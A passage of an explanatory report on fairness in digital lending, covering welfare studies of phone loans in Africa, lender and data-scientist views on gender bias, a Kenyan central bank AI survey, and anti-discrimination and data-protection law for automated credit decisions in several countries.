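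*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studied about 4,000 people in Malawi near the cut-off for Kutchova, a digital loan that relaunched in July 2019. Phone surveys that autumn and again in March and April 2020 reached most people only once. The usual first loan was worth about $1.40, and people just above the cut-off borrowed only about $2 more over nine months than people just below it. Among those just below, 55% said they were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those just above. A broader index of financial security did not change. Hardly anyone used the loans in an emergency, since the median emergency cost $26.

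A fourth study, *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024), found much larger gains. It used data from a lender in Kenya that in April 2018 began randomly approving some applicants its model had rejected. The study compared 5,023 of these people with 4,352 who were still refused, and followed them until January 2022 at the latest. The borrowers' reported monthly income was 20.8% higher, and they were 23.5% more likely to have work.

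This estimate is probably too high. The lender asked about income only when someone applied for a loan, so the main comparison covers only people who applied again. It leaves out borrowers who defaulted and didn't return to the lender, whereas refused applicants had no loan from the lender to default on. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with data that the app collects automatically, and found similar gains in money transfers and travel. These data don't include income, and the app stops collecting them when a person deletes it.

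Robinson and colleagues reviewed eight studies of digital credit, but only the Nigerian, M-Shwari and Malawian ones measured borrowers' welfare in detail. None found significant average harm. The reviewers caution that the studies were designed to measure averages and too small to show whether loans hurt particular kinds of borrower.

*Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues, 2026) reviews 405 studies of credit for people on low incomes, most of it not digital. The review found harm concentrated among very poor people who borrow repeatedly for everyday spending, first-time entrepreneurs with large loans, and people who face repeated shocks but must repay on a rigid schedule. It also describes women who are liable for a loan but do not control how the household spends it. A lender that approved more such women would score better on demographic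 parity but leave them in debt for money they did not control.

### What late payment and default cost the borrower

M-Shwari's fee of 7.5% for 30 days amounts to about 91% a year, or 140% with compounding. Kutchova's 10% for 15 days is more than 240% a year without compounding. These annual rates overstate the burden of a single small loan. Among M-Shwari borrowers near the cut-off, interest came to only 1.2% of a year's household consumption.

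Late fees can cost more than interest. Malawian borrowers repaid 38% of Kutchova loans on time and 47% in full but late, and they repaid nothing on 11%. The published terms listed a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days, but the lender charged 12.5% after the first 15 days and another 10% after the next 15. With the original 10% fee, a borrower could owe 32.5% in fees within a month. About a fifth of late repayments arrived within a day of the deadline, usually because the phone company took the money from the borrower's wallet and added the fee. Those borrowers had the money and could have avoided the charge.

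Brailovskaya and colleagues point out that late payers bring in the most profit, so a model trained to predict profit instead of repayment would learn to favour them. If one group had more late payers, its approval rate would rise, and an audit of approval rates would show this as progress.

In a randomised trial with 26,467 customers, those who received a 15-minute automated phone lesson on the cost of borrowing understood the terms better but borrowed slightly more. Their rate of defaulting at least once within nine months rose by 1.6 percentage points from 19.7%.

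The consequences of a default depend on how the lender responds. In Malawi, the phone company told the researchers that it had not reported anyone to a credit bureau, so the main penalty was losing access to further loans. Kenyan lenders do report defaulters. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites an estimate that Kenyan bureaus had negative records on 3.2 million people by 2020, and that most of the defaults involved phone loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues give a lower figure of 2.6 million people.

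Default rates also vary widely. In the studies that Robinson and colleagues reviewed, they ranged from under 1% among mobile-money agents in Myanmar to 27% at an online lender in Mexico that has since closed its product. Mwesigwa and colleagues report rates of up to 40% in Kenya. Some loan apps have also tried to shame late payers by messaging the borrowers' contacts. Brailovskaya and colleagues report that unlicensed apps in India collected debts so aggressively that the central bank banned many of them from Google's app store. The welfare studies would miss such harm because they cover large lenders that agreed to share their data.

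Some people who default can still be good customers. Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, in *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, ran a trial with people who were 90 to 150 days late in repaying a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa. Of those who received only weekly reminders, 16% paid something, compared with 25% of those offered four weekly instalments. About 80% of the people who settled their debt took a new loan, and in the instalment group about 80% of these borrowers repaid the new loan. Messages explaining that repayment would restore access to credit did not raise repayment on average and may have increased stress.

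### Which mistake is worse for the borrower

In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the lender earned 15 on a good loan of 100 and lost 85 on a bad one, so lending to someone who defaulted was always a worse mistake for the lender than refusing someone who would have repaid. For applicants, which mistake is worse depends on how the loan affects them.

Let $b$ be what a borrower who repays gains from the loan after paying the fee. Let $d$ be what a borrower who defaults loses, after allowing for the money they keep. At a default risk of $p$, the loan helps on average if

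$$(1-p)\,b - p\,d > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+d}$$

A person who is refused a loan they would have repaid loses $b$, and a person who is given a loan and defaults loses $d$. The table uses invented values of $b$ and $d$ for a loan of KSh 1,000. Its last two columns apply these values to the earlier example, where the lender could reach demographic parity by approving 200 more women at 20% risk or by refusing 200 men at 10% risk.

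| Effect of the loan | Cost of refusing a repayer | Cost of lending to a defaulter | Loan helps if default risk is below | Total effect on the 200 women approved | Total effect on the 200 men refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, and default has mild consequences | 300 | 100 | 75% | +44,000 | −52,000 |
| Useful, but defaulters are blacklisted | 300 | 600 | 33% | +24,000 | −42,000 |
| Barely useful, and defaulters are blacklisted | 50 | 600 | 8% | −16,000 | +3,000 |
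| Harmful even to people who repay | −100 | 600 | never | −40,000 | +30,000 |

In the first row, refusing someone who would repay does more harm than lending to someone who would default. In the second, lending to a defaulter does more harm per person, but the extra loans still help the women overall because 160 repay and only 40 default. In the last two rows, the extra loans hurt the women, and the men are better off refused. Levelling down then does less harm than approving more people, although it looked like the worst way to meet a fairness constraint. Demographic parity does not distinguish these cases because the approval rates are the same in every row. Equal opportunity does not either, and it leaves out the 40 women who default.

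The trials suggest that the last row is wrong for the average borrower they studied, at least in the short run, but they do not settle which of the other rows is right. They measure the combined effect $(1-p)b - pd$. Researchers cannot separate its two parts by comparing defaulters with refused applicants, because they do not know which refused applicants would have defaulted.

In Nigeria, the estimated gain in well-being from loans was larger for people with lower scores, the opposite of what we would expect if default did great damage. But the difference was not statistically significant, and three months is too short for the damage from a default to show fully. Where the third row does apply, a lender needs to check whether an applicant can afford the loan as well as whether the group's approval rate is equal to other groups'.

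### What random approvals reveal about refused applicants

Random approvals also avoid the problem of selective labels, which is why RappiCard plans to use them in Mexico. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders commonly run such experiments to test their scoring models and find out whether they could safely lend more.

A lender can use the same data to measure equal opportunity. In the earlier example, it approves 500 of the 1,000 women, and 460 of them repay. Suppose it also approves a random 100 of the other 500, and 76 repay. It can then estimate that 380 of those 500 would have repaid, so its usual rule approves 460 of an estimated 840 creditworthy women, or 55%. If it also approves a random 100 of the 300 men it would otherwise refuse, and 77 repay, the same calculation gives 74% for men. The women's figure is accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

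The experiment would cost the lender about 1,730, or 19% of its profit on the 2,000 applicants. But a sample of 100 women and 100 men is nearly as accurate for a much larger lender, and with 200,000 applicants it would cost about 0.2% of profit.

The experiment can also harm borrowers. About 47 of the 200 people would default, and if the lender reported them to a credit bureau, they could suffer for years from a loan that they would not have received under the lender's own model. The lender could start them on small loans and, after the loans end, leave the defaults off their credit records. If it told borrowers in advance that defaults would be left off, fewer might repay, and the experiment would overstate the risk of lending to refused applicants.

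A lender that also surveys the people it approves at random can find out whether loans help women as much as men. In Nigeria, the estimated gain in well-being was nearly the same for both sexes, but the margin of error on the difference was about ±0.48 standard deviations, larger than the gain itself. Quadrupling the number of people below the cut-off, to roughly 1,000–1,200, would halve that margin to about ±0.24.

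## What lenders, data scientists and borrowers count as fair

When they enter a new country, several lending-app companies lend almost at random to learn who repays. Few of them test whether their models treat women and men alike, because most believe that a model is fair if it doesn't use gender.

In *The gendered algorithm*, an Oxford thesis on lending apps in low- and middle-income countries, Smith (2025) traces this belief to the people who build, run and fund the apps. Smith interviewed 25 of them between August 2023 and February 2024: 12 managers, 7 data scientists, 4 investors and 2 researchers who work with the companies.

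### Fair because the model is blind

Most of the people Smith interviewed either did not think about fairness or said they achieved it by leaving gender out of the model. The co-founder of an Indian company said it collects no data on gender, religion or race, and that "data will never lie". Others called their app fair because anyone with a phone can download it, or because it lends to day labourers whom banks ignore. One man at an American company called fairness "a US kind of question".

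Several people equated fairness with accuracy. The chief executive of a Californian company, who had trained in machine learning, argued that women in his markets have less money than men, so giving them lower scores is not biased if the scores are accurate. He added that lending to people who cannot repay harms them. His position is a serious one and close to calibration within groups, but a company that never records gender cannot check whether its scores meet that standard.

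Some interviewees knew that a model can infer gender from other data. One took this as a reason not to add gender. But as the example of night calls showed, a model recovers only part of gender's effect this way. Another interviewee said that customers with more than 12 finance apps on their phones are over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. His company does not try to explain such patterns, so it cannot tell whether any of them is a proxy.

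Interviewees reported lending to fewer women than men, and lending women smaller sums. Women made up 20 to 30% of borrowers at two companies in India, about 35% at one in Kenya, and nearly half at companies in Mexico and the Philippines. These shares depend on who applies, so they do not show that the models are unfair. Suppose 300 women and 700 men apply for loans, and the lender approves 175 of the women and 325 of the men. Women get 35% of the loans, even though the lender approves 58% of the women and 46% of the men. The interviewees did not say whether lenders offered women smaller loans or women asked for less.

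They also agreed that women repay better than men. This alone is weak evidence of bias, but it is odd that profit-seeking companies that believed it had not looked further. One employee in India said that nobody had ever raised the question.

Interviewees attributed the gap to causes outside the company. They said that fewer women apply, that the man usually keeps the smartphone when a household has only one, and that women are less often in formal jobs, which raise an applicant's score. None of them wanted equal approval rates, and several said that correcting society's inequalities was not a lender's job. One company in East Africa had nevertheless begun to offer its credit assessment on basic phones to reach more women.

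These interviews are good evidence of how people in the business reason but weak evidence of what their models do. Smith invited more than 160 people, and the 25 who accepted may be unusually interested in the subject or confident about their record. Fifteen worked in the United States and only one in Kenya. Smith asked every interviewee for data on borrowers by gender and received none, so all the figures are estimates from memory.

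### When fairness means equal profit

Only one interviewee described a numerical test of fairness. She worked for a company that lends in several countries and compared the company's credit margin, roughly its revenue minus its losses, across groups of customers. If one group brought in more revenue than its risk justified, she considered that unfair, and the company would lower that group's interest rate or raise the others'. Her company was also the only one with an ethics committee.

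Coots and colleagues used much the same logic when they compared profits on loans to women and men in the United States. This test is less reliable where lenders earn a lot from late fees, because a group that pays late can be as profitable as one that pays on time.

Two large companies said they approve people partly on "lifetime value", the revenue they expect from a customer over time minus the cost of finding and serving that customer. This can work against reliable borrowers. In an invented example, a woman borrows KSh 1,000 and a man borrows KSh 2,000, each five times a year. Both pay a 7.5% fee on each loan, and the man also pays two late fees of KSh 150. She pays KSh 375 in fees over the year and he pays KSh 1,050, so if both cost the same to find and serve, he has the higher lifetime value despite paying late twice.

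| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the year | 375 | 750 |
| Late fees | 0 | 300 |
| Chance of defaulting on one loan during the year | 5% | 15% |
| Average loss from default | 50 | 300 |
| Value to the lender | 325 | 750 |

If serving a customer costs KSh 400 a year, the lender approves the man and refuses the woman, although he is three times as likely to default. It can do this without knowing anyone's gender. Smith suspects that using lifetime value leads lenders to favour men, but had no company data to test this.

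Chu and colleagues (2023), whom Smith cites, found that when a Chinese lending platform let machine learning set interest rates, women paid more. They were less likely to turn down an expensive loan, though they were not riskier borrowers.

Money also limits how much companies check for fairness. A researcher at an organisation that invests in lending apps told Smith that companies have to meet growth targets agreed with their investors and would need more resources to build fairness checks. Venture capital for financial technology fell by 42% in 2023, and one company president said most firms like his were losing money.

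### How teams in Nairobi decide what counts as risk

The belief that data need no interpretation is hard to reconcile with how people make the data. Mwesigwa and colleagues observed people making data in Nairobi between February and November 2025. Mwesigwa spent time with four start-ups, attended 11 industry events and conducted 32 interviews with 30 people, most of them data scientists, bankers and other professionals.

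Safaricom holds the richest records of how Kenyans earn and spend. At a workshop on sharing financial data, representatives of phone companies and banks argued that they had paid to collect their data and would not give it away. Start-ups therefore rebuild the records from borrowers' text messages, and somebody has to decide what each message means. One contractor labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley company that wanted to lend in Kenya. The contractor added food and sports betting to the client's categories, which included names, amounts and utilities, so a model could treat betting as a sign of risk.

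A new lender also has no repayment data, so experienced credit officers give points to characteristics they believe matter. A data scientist who had built such scorecards for a large bank called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork".

The first model built by Moonshot, the start-up that adjusts loan sizes to risk, relied on how much money had passed through a person's accounts in the past six months, and only about 20% of borrowers repaid. According to one of its staff, people who handled a lot of money borrowed from five or six lenders at once, did not mind small penalties and repaid when it suited them. The company then used surveys and focus groups to understand who chooses to repay.

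Smith's interviewees described a gender gap and assumed that women's lower incomes and less formal jobs justify their lower scores. If income is a weak predictor of who repays a loan of KSh 500, a model that relies on it refuses women without becoming more accurate. Moonshot's failure is one early experiment, but any lender could test this by removing income from its model and comparing the AUC before and after.

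Teams also argue over whether a model works. When Moonshot launched a new score, it claimed that the score was 80% better than three unnamed industry-standard scores at separating good borrowers from bad. It also claimed that the score was fairer to young and rural people, but the researchers do not report any test of this.

Bank staff also distrust scorecards that have a high Gini coefficient but many defaults, though the two can occur together. When lenders distrust a score, they fall back on judgement. At some savings cooperatives, people listed as defaulters by credit bureaus still get loans because they know a director or loan officer. An engineer at a phone company blamed this practice for many of the country's bad loans.

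Some practitioners doubted that a credit score means much for someone who has never borrowed. One who had built risk models abroad said that in Kenya it is good not to have formal debt. A lender that treats a thin credit file as a warning sign may therefore penalise people for behaviour their neighbours consider prudent.

### A lender that put access first

The engineer told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing credit scores shut out most of the population, so the team behind the Hustler Fund, the Kenyan government's phone-based lender, left out two common inputs, gambling and the amount of money passing through an account. By his estimate, well under 40% of the Fund's loans are repaid, compared with about 60% of mobile loans generally. The Kenya Human Rights Commission put the Fund's default rate at 68.3% in 2025 and called for the Fund to be abolished.

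Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the defaults came from dropping the two inputs, because the Fund changed other things too. The president announced that the Fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus, which removed a reason to repay. The engineer also said that the companies involved saw the Fund as a political promise rather than a business.

The official in charge defended the Fund as a remedy for a market that had failed people without formal jobs. She also called Kenyans "serial defaulters" and said that 5 million of the Fund's 26 million borrowers were repaying well.

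### How borrowers are fitted to the model

Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that teams adjust their credit scoring models until banks, regulators and customers accept them, and that lenders also press borrowers to behave in ways the models can handle.

Phone sharing is their clearest example. Moonshot becomes suspicious if one device has sent 20 loan applications in ten days from four phone numbers. That may be fraud, but relatives and neighbours in poor areas often share a phone. The company also checks whether other people borrow on a customer's device, so a family that wants good scores has a reason to stop sharing. That would be hardest on members who cannot afford a phone. Women are less likely to own one, so the check may affect them more, but nobody has measured this.

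Phone numbers cause a similar problem. Phone companies reissue numbers that have been out of use for some time, and lenders often identify borrowers by number. The engineer described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people. A new owner can inherit the previous owner's debt and even a bad record at a credit bureau.

Borrowers also change their behaviour in response to scoring. A data scientist at a large bank said customers had realised that frequent transactions raised their loan limits. The bank then capped the effect and now takes 85% of its final score from the credit bureau. As a result, people with no bureau record have less chance to show they are creditworthy through their account activity, which is what alternative data were supposed to allow.

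The researchers directly observed how teams label ordinary behaviour as risky. Their evidence that borrowers change how they live in response is weaker, because the study reports mainly on professionals, and much of its information about borrowers comes from lenders who worry about cheating.

### What Kenyan lenders told the central bank

Surveys can show how common these practices are. In the Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* (2025), 125 institutions, including 70 digital lenders and three credit bureaus, described their use of AI at the end of 2024. None of the credit bureaus used it. TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* gives the breakdown of credit scoring by type of lender.

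| | Commercial banks | Microfinance banks | Digital lenders | All institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 66% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| *Among those that use AI:* | | | | |
| Use it to assess credit risk | 45% | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Have measures against bias | 68% | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| Have measures to make models explainable | 56% | 75% | 50% | 56% |
| Name model bias as a risk | 40% | 25% | 27% | 32% |
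| *Among all institutions:* | | | | |
| Want guidance on AI from the central bank | 92% | 100% | 91% | 93% |

By these figures, about 24 of the 70 digital lenders used AI to assess credit risk. The number that score applicants by computer is probably higher, since some lenders may not consider logistic regression AI.

The 62% with measures against bias includes lenders using several different practices. The first that the Central Bank of Kenya lists is leaving gender, race and age out of the model, which Smith's interviewees also relied on. Others are regular audits and human review of important decisions. The central bank does not report how many lenders use each, so the share that compares outcomes for women and men could be far below 62%.

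The question about explaining decisions also covers every use of AI, and 68% of AI users had generative tools such as chatbots. A lender could have answered yes without being able to explain a refusal to an applicant. Lenders also had a reason to report good controls, because they were describing themselves to their own supervisor.

A third of the digital lenders that used AI said that the design of the models gave their customers unequal access to its benefits. Institutions asked for guidance on bias, fairness in decisions, and who is accountable for those decisions, and the central bank said it had begun writing some.

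Lenders that leave gender out of credit scoring may still consider it when designing products. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Sector Innovation Survey 2025* found that 46% of the 52 banks and microfinance banks it covered had products tailored for women. A bank may design an account for women and still consider it improper to check whether its credit model treats them well.

### What the public thinks

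These studies cover borrowers much less than lenders. Smith's thesis also covers users of lending apps, and both women and men reported benefits, though access and use still differed by gender. These reports of benefits do not show which rules for granting loans the users would consider fair.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* They asked Americans online to judge three ways of dividing loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. A lender could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates, so that an applicant with a rate of 80% would get two thirds of the money and one with a rate of 40% would get one third. People generally preferred the proportional split, which is similar in principle to Moonshot's sliding loan sizes. When participants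 also learned the applicants' race, their answers showed some support for affirmative action.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause found that demographic parity most closely matched people's judgements of fairness. But they asked about predictions of crime and skin cancer, so the result may not apply to loans, where a mistaken approval can leave the borrower in debt. Both teams recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and neither result is much evidence of what borrowers in Kenya or India would choose.

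Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. They argue that fairness methods developed in the West rest on assumptions that often fail in India. Data can misrepresent people who share phones or leave few digital traces, and caste and religion matter as well as gender. They warn that adapting these methods to India could be "window dressing" if the people affected have no power to question the systems.

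Their objection applies to every fairness measure calculated only from applicants. A lender could satisfy equal opportunity by approving 80% of creditworthy female applicants and 80% of creditworthy male applicants, even if most women in a district never apply because their husbands keep the phone.

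## Legal standards for automated credit decisions

Discrimination law covers complaints that a lender treats one group worse than another, and data protection law covers complaints about automated loan refusals that the lender won't explain. A phone lender in an emerging market is usually subject to both, but often under general laws that legislators wrote without credit scoring in mind.

### Treatment and impact

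The United States has the most developed law on discrimination in lending, and lawyers elsewhere often borrow its terms. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act.

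Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, such as gender. An applicant can prove it directly, for instance from a model's list of variables. Without direct evidence, a woman alleging gender discrimination has to show that she was qualified and that the lender refused her while treating similar men better. The lender must then give a legitimate reason, and she wins if she shows that the reason is a pretext. A lender that uses gender to help women also commits disparate treatment, because it disadvantages men on the basis of their gender.

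Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender's intentions. American courts developed the idea in employment cases, beginning with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. In a credit case, the applicant has to identify the rule and show that it causes the unequal burden. The lender must then show that the rule serves a real business need. Even if it does, the applicant can win by pointing to another rule that would meet the need with less effect on the group.

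The lender in the earlier example approved 70% of men and 50% of women. Women's approval rate was 71% of men's, below the 80% that US agencies treat as a rough warning sign in employment cases. The lender could reply that it refuses everyone with a default risk above 15% because it would lose money on them. That is a strong defence if its predictions are calibrated within each group. But better data on women raised both their approval rate, to 65%, and the lender's profit, so an applicant could propose using that data as a less discriminatory alternative. Approving 200 more women at 20% risk would be a much weaker alternative, because it would cost the lender 11% of its profit and courts generally expect an alternative to serve the lender's needs about as well.

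A disparate-impact case starts from a gap in approval rates, the same gap that demographic parity measures, but the lender can justify the gap on the basis of risk. Equal opportunity is harder to use in court because an applicant cannot find out how many refused women would have repaid.

### The American rule of 2026

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed dropping disparate impact from Regulation B (CFPB, 2025). The proposal received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB adopted it unchanged on 22 April 2026 in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

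The legal dispute is over whether the wording of ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under employment and housing laws, largely because their text refers to the effects of an action. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such language, since it only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a trait. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976, one of which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents of the CFPB's view reply that the Act's text does cover effects, and that decades of regulation and court decisions support them. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

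The two sides also disagree about how the disparate impact doctrine affects lenders. The CFPB fears that, to avoid lawsuits, lenders will consider race or sex when they design their rules, and that uncertainty will discourage them from using new methods. Many opponents think the doctrine matters more as lenders adopt AI. The CFPB is right that a lender can close a gap by setting separate cut-offs for men and women, which means using sex openly. But a lender can also close part of the gap by collecting better data, without using sex in its decisions.

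Under the new rule, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it works as a proxy for a protected attribute and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people with that attribute. The lender whose model learned to treat weekend-night calls as a sign of risk refused 200 women with a true risk of 8%, but it would not break this rule because nobody intended the result. A lender that used night calls to exclude men would break it. If Barocas and Selbst are right that discrimination by models is almost always unintentional, a test of intent will miss most of it.

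Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. In their complaint (NFHA, 2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in that state on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this suit as widening a continuing legal battle. No reported ruling has blocked the rule, so it applies while the cases proceed.

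Disparate-impact claims are still allowed under other American laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

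The CFPB's rule also restricts lending programmes meant to help particular groups. For-profit lenders could previously reserve a programme for people of a particular sex or race who would probably not get credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. They can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

### South Africa, Kenya, India and Mexico

Section 61 of South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 forbids lenders to discriminate unfairly, directly or indirectly, when they assess applicants, refuse them or set their terms. It lets lenders choose their own scoring models, provided that the statistical analysis behind a model does not classify risk by a ground on which the constitution prohibits unfair discrimination, such as sex or race. TymeBank uses a gender-blind score for this reason.

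South African applicants also have a lighter burden of proof than American ones. Under South Africa's equality act of 2000, a complainant only has to make out an initial case, which the respondent must then disprove. Discrimination on a listed ground such as sex counts as unfair unless the respondent proves that it is fair. In the United States, an applicant who alleges disparate treatment has to prove it.

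Kenya has no credit law as specific as this. Article 27 of its 2010 constitution forbids the state and private persons from discriminating, directly or indirectly, on grounds that include sex, marital status, ethnic or social origin and religion. It therefore covers a scoring model that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one ethnic group. It does not set out who must prove what, or whether a difference in default risk justifies a difference in approvals, so Kenyan courts would have to decide these questions. Article 27 also requires the state to take affirmative action for groups that suffered discrimination in the past. The government's Hustler Fund could rely on this if it favoured women, but it is less clear whether a private lender could.

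In India, the constitution's ban on discrimination mainly binds the state. Under the Reserve Bank of India's fair practices code, banks must not discriminate by sex, caste or religion in lending, though they may take part in credit schemes for weaker sections of society. Many phone lenders, however, are not banks. Indian credit law also has no developed equivalent of disparate impact, so an applicant whose score falls because of her district would find it hard to argue that the model penalised her caste.

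Mexico lets lenders use gender, and its 2021 rule on bank reserves assigns a lower default risk to many loans to women. Banks must hold reserves equal to their expected loss, which is the chance of default times the share of the loan lost in a default times the loan's size. In a hypothetical example, a loan of 10,000 pesos with a 10% default risk and a 75% loss needs a reserve of 750 pesos. If the rule lowers the risk to 9.5%, the reserve falls to about 712. Without the rule, the bank would still eventually get the other 38 pesos back if the expected losses did not occur, so it gains only the use of that money for a time. The incentive is mild, but the rule commits the regulator to the view that a lender may treat women as safer borrowers because they are safer on average.

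| Country | May a lender use gender in its model? | Can a neutral model be unlawful because of its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Not under Regulation B since July 2026, but possibly under state law |
| South Africa | No | Yes, if the discrimination is unfair |
| Kenya | Unsettled | Yes, under Article 27 |
| India | Banks may not discriminate by sex, except in schemes for weaker sections | No clear rule |
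| Mexico | Yes | In principle, because its anti-discrimination law covers results as well as aims |

### A model that is lawful in Mexico and barred in the United States

Mexican lenders may use the separate models for women and men that Chioda and colleagues tested, but American lenders may not. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a scoring system to use age but no other protected attribute, and choosing a formula by the applicant's sex makes sex a variable. American lenders could not use the pooled comparison model either, because it took gender as an input. South Africa's section 61 would prohibit both approaches.

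In Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi used a simpler model, much like the AB Bank Zambia scorecard that gave women extra points. It scored applicants for online credit by sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It refused a Finnish-speaking man in a rural area who would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ordered the company to stop or face a €100,000 fine, and objected that it had judged him by other people's payment behaviour instead of his own.

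Aigner and Cain's point about test scores implies that the tribunal's objection applies to any score, but applicants cannot change their sex or mother tongue.

### What Kenyan law gives a refused applicant

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that another law authorises, or to which the person consented. Most phone lenders would claim one of these exceptions. Even then, the lender must notify the applicant in writing that a computer made the decision. The applicant can ask the lender to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing, and the lender must reply with the outcome.

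Regulation 22 of the General Regulations of 2021 also requires lenders that make automated decisions to prevent errors, use appropriate statistical methods, and process data in a way that eliminates discriminatory effects and bias. It does not mention intent or make an exception for business need. Taken literally, it is stricter than American disparate-impact law has ever been, and it could be impossible to satisfy because the main fairness measures usually conflict when groups' default rates differ. A court or regulator would have to decide which effects count as discriminatory.

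The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued in July, explains how Kenya's data regulator interprets these laws. It classes credit scoring as high-risk. A lender must assess the risks before it starts, regularly audit the model's results for bias, offer human review, and explain the main factors behind a score on request. The commissioner also warns of proxy discrimination and counts scores and other inferences as personal data that people have a right to access. M-Shwari's bank, which never disclosed its customers' scores under the terms described earlier, would have to give customers access to them to comply.

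The guidance is stricter than the Act on automated decisions. Lenders following the guidance should ensure that a person is meaningfully involved in significant decisions. The guidance does not discuss the Act's exception for contracts. Lenders should also inform people when a decision was automated and offer review afterwards, which would be unnecessary if a person had been involved from the start. A lender that decides automatically and reviews refusals on request probably complies with section 35, but it is uncertain whether this would satisfy the commissioner.

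A lender needs a legal basis for using phone records. M-Shwari's customers agree to share theirs when they accept the terms, but the commissioner considers consent unsuitable where people have to give it to get a service. The lender can instead argue that it needs the data to assess an application. This basis covers only necessary data. A lender could test whether each kind of data is necessary by removing it and measuring the change in AUC. Neighbourhood statistics would have failed this test in the Mexican study, where the AUC hardly changed without them.

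The guidance is inconsistent on social data. In one example, it condemns a lender for collecting contact lists and social media activity. In a case study, it lists the duties of a lender that scores people on mobile transactions and "social metadata" but does not object to the data.

### What an explanation and a review can achieve

With a logistic regression, finding the main factors is easy. Suppose a typical approved customer has a 10% risk, or a value of −2.2 in the exponent of the formula ($b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots$). A refused applicant's low balance adds 0.6, her many days without airtime add 0.9, and her recently activated phone number adds 0.1. The total is −0.6, or a 35% risk. The lender can truthfully tell her that the main factors were running out of airtime and keeping little money in her account.

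An individual explanation helps an applicant correct mistakes and perhaps improve her score. It does not help her find out whether the model treats women unfairly, because a proxy for sex looks like any other variable in the explanation. Only a comparison of many women and men can reveal unfair treatment. People can also learn from explanations what to fake, though Björkegren and co-workers' method for building models that withstand manipulation would reduce this problem.

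Human review would help most where the lender's facts are wrong. For example, a reviewer could discover within minutes that an applicant's reissued phone number still carries its previous owner's debts. Many applicants refused on correct facts would also have repaid, but a reviewer looking at the same data as the model cannot tell which ones unless the applicant supplies something new, such as a shop's sales records. Reviewers with discretion can also bring back the biases of loan officers, so a lender should compare how often women and men win their reviews.

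The staff time needed for reviews depends on how many refused applicants request one. If a lender refuses 400,000 applicants a month, 1% of them request a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time staff. If 10% requested one, the lender would need more than 60.

### Proving that a borrower can repay

Kenyan authorities are also considering a rule that would affect approvals as well as refusals. TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* describes a draft framework of March 2026, backed by the Central Bank of Kenya and two other regulators. Banks, phone-based lenders and mobile-money companies would all have to check a borrower's income, expenses and debts, and document that the borrower could repay without financial hardship. They would also have to consider options such as restructuring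 a loan before enforcing it.

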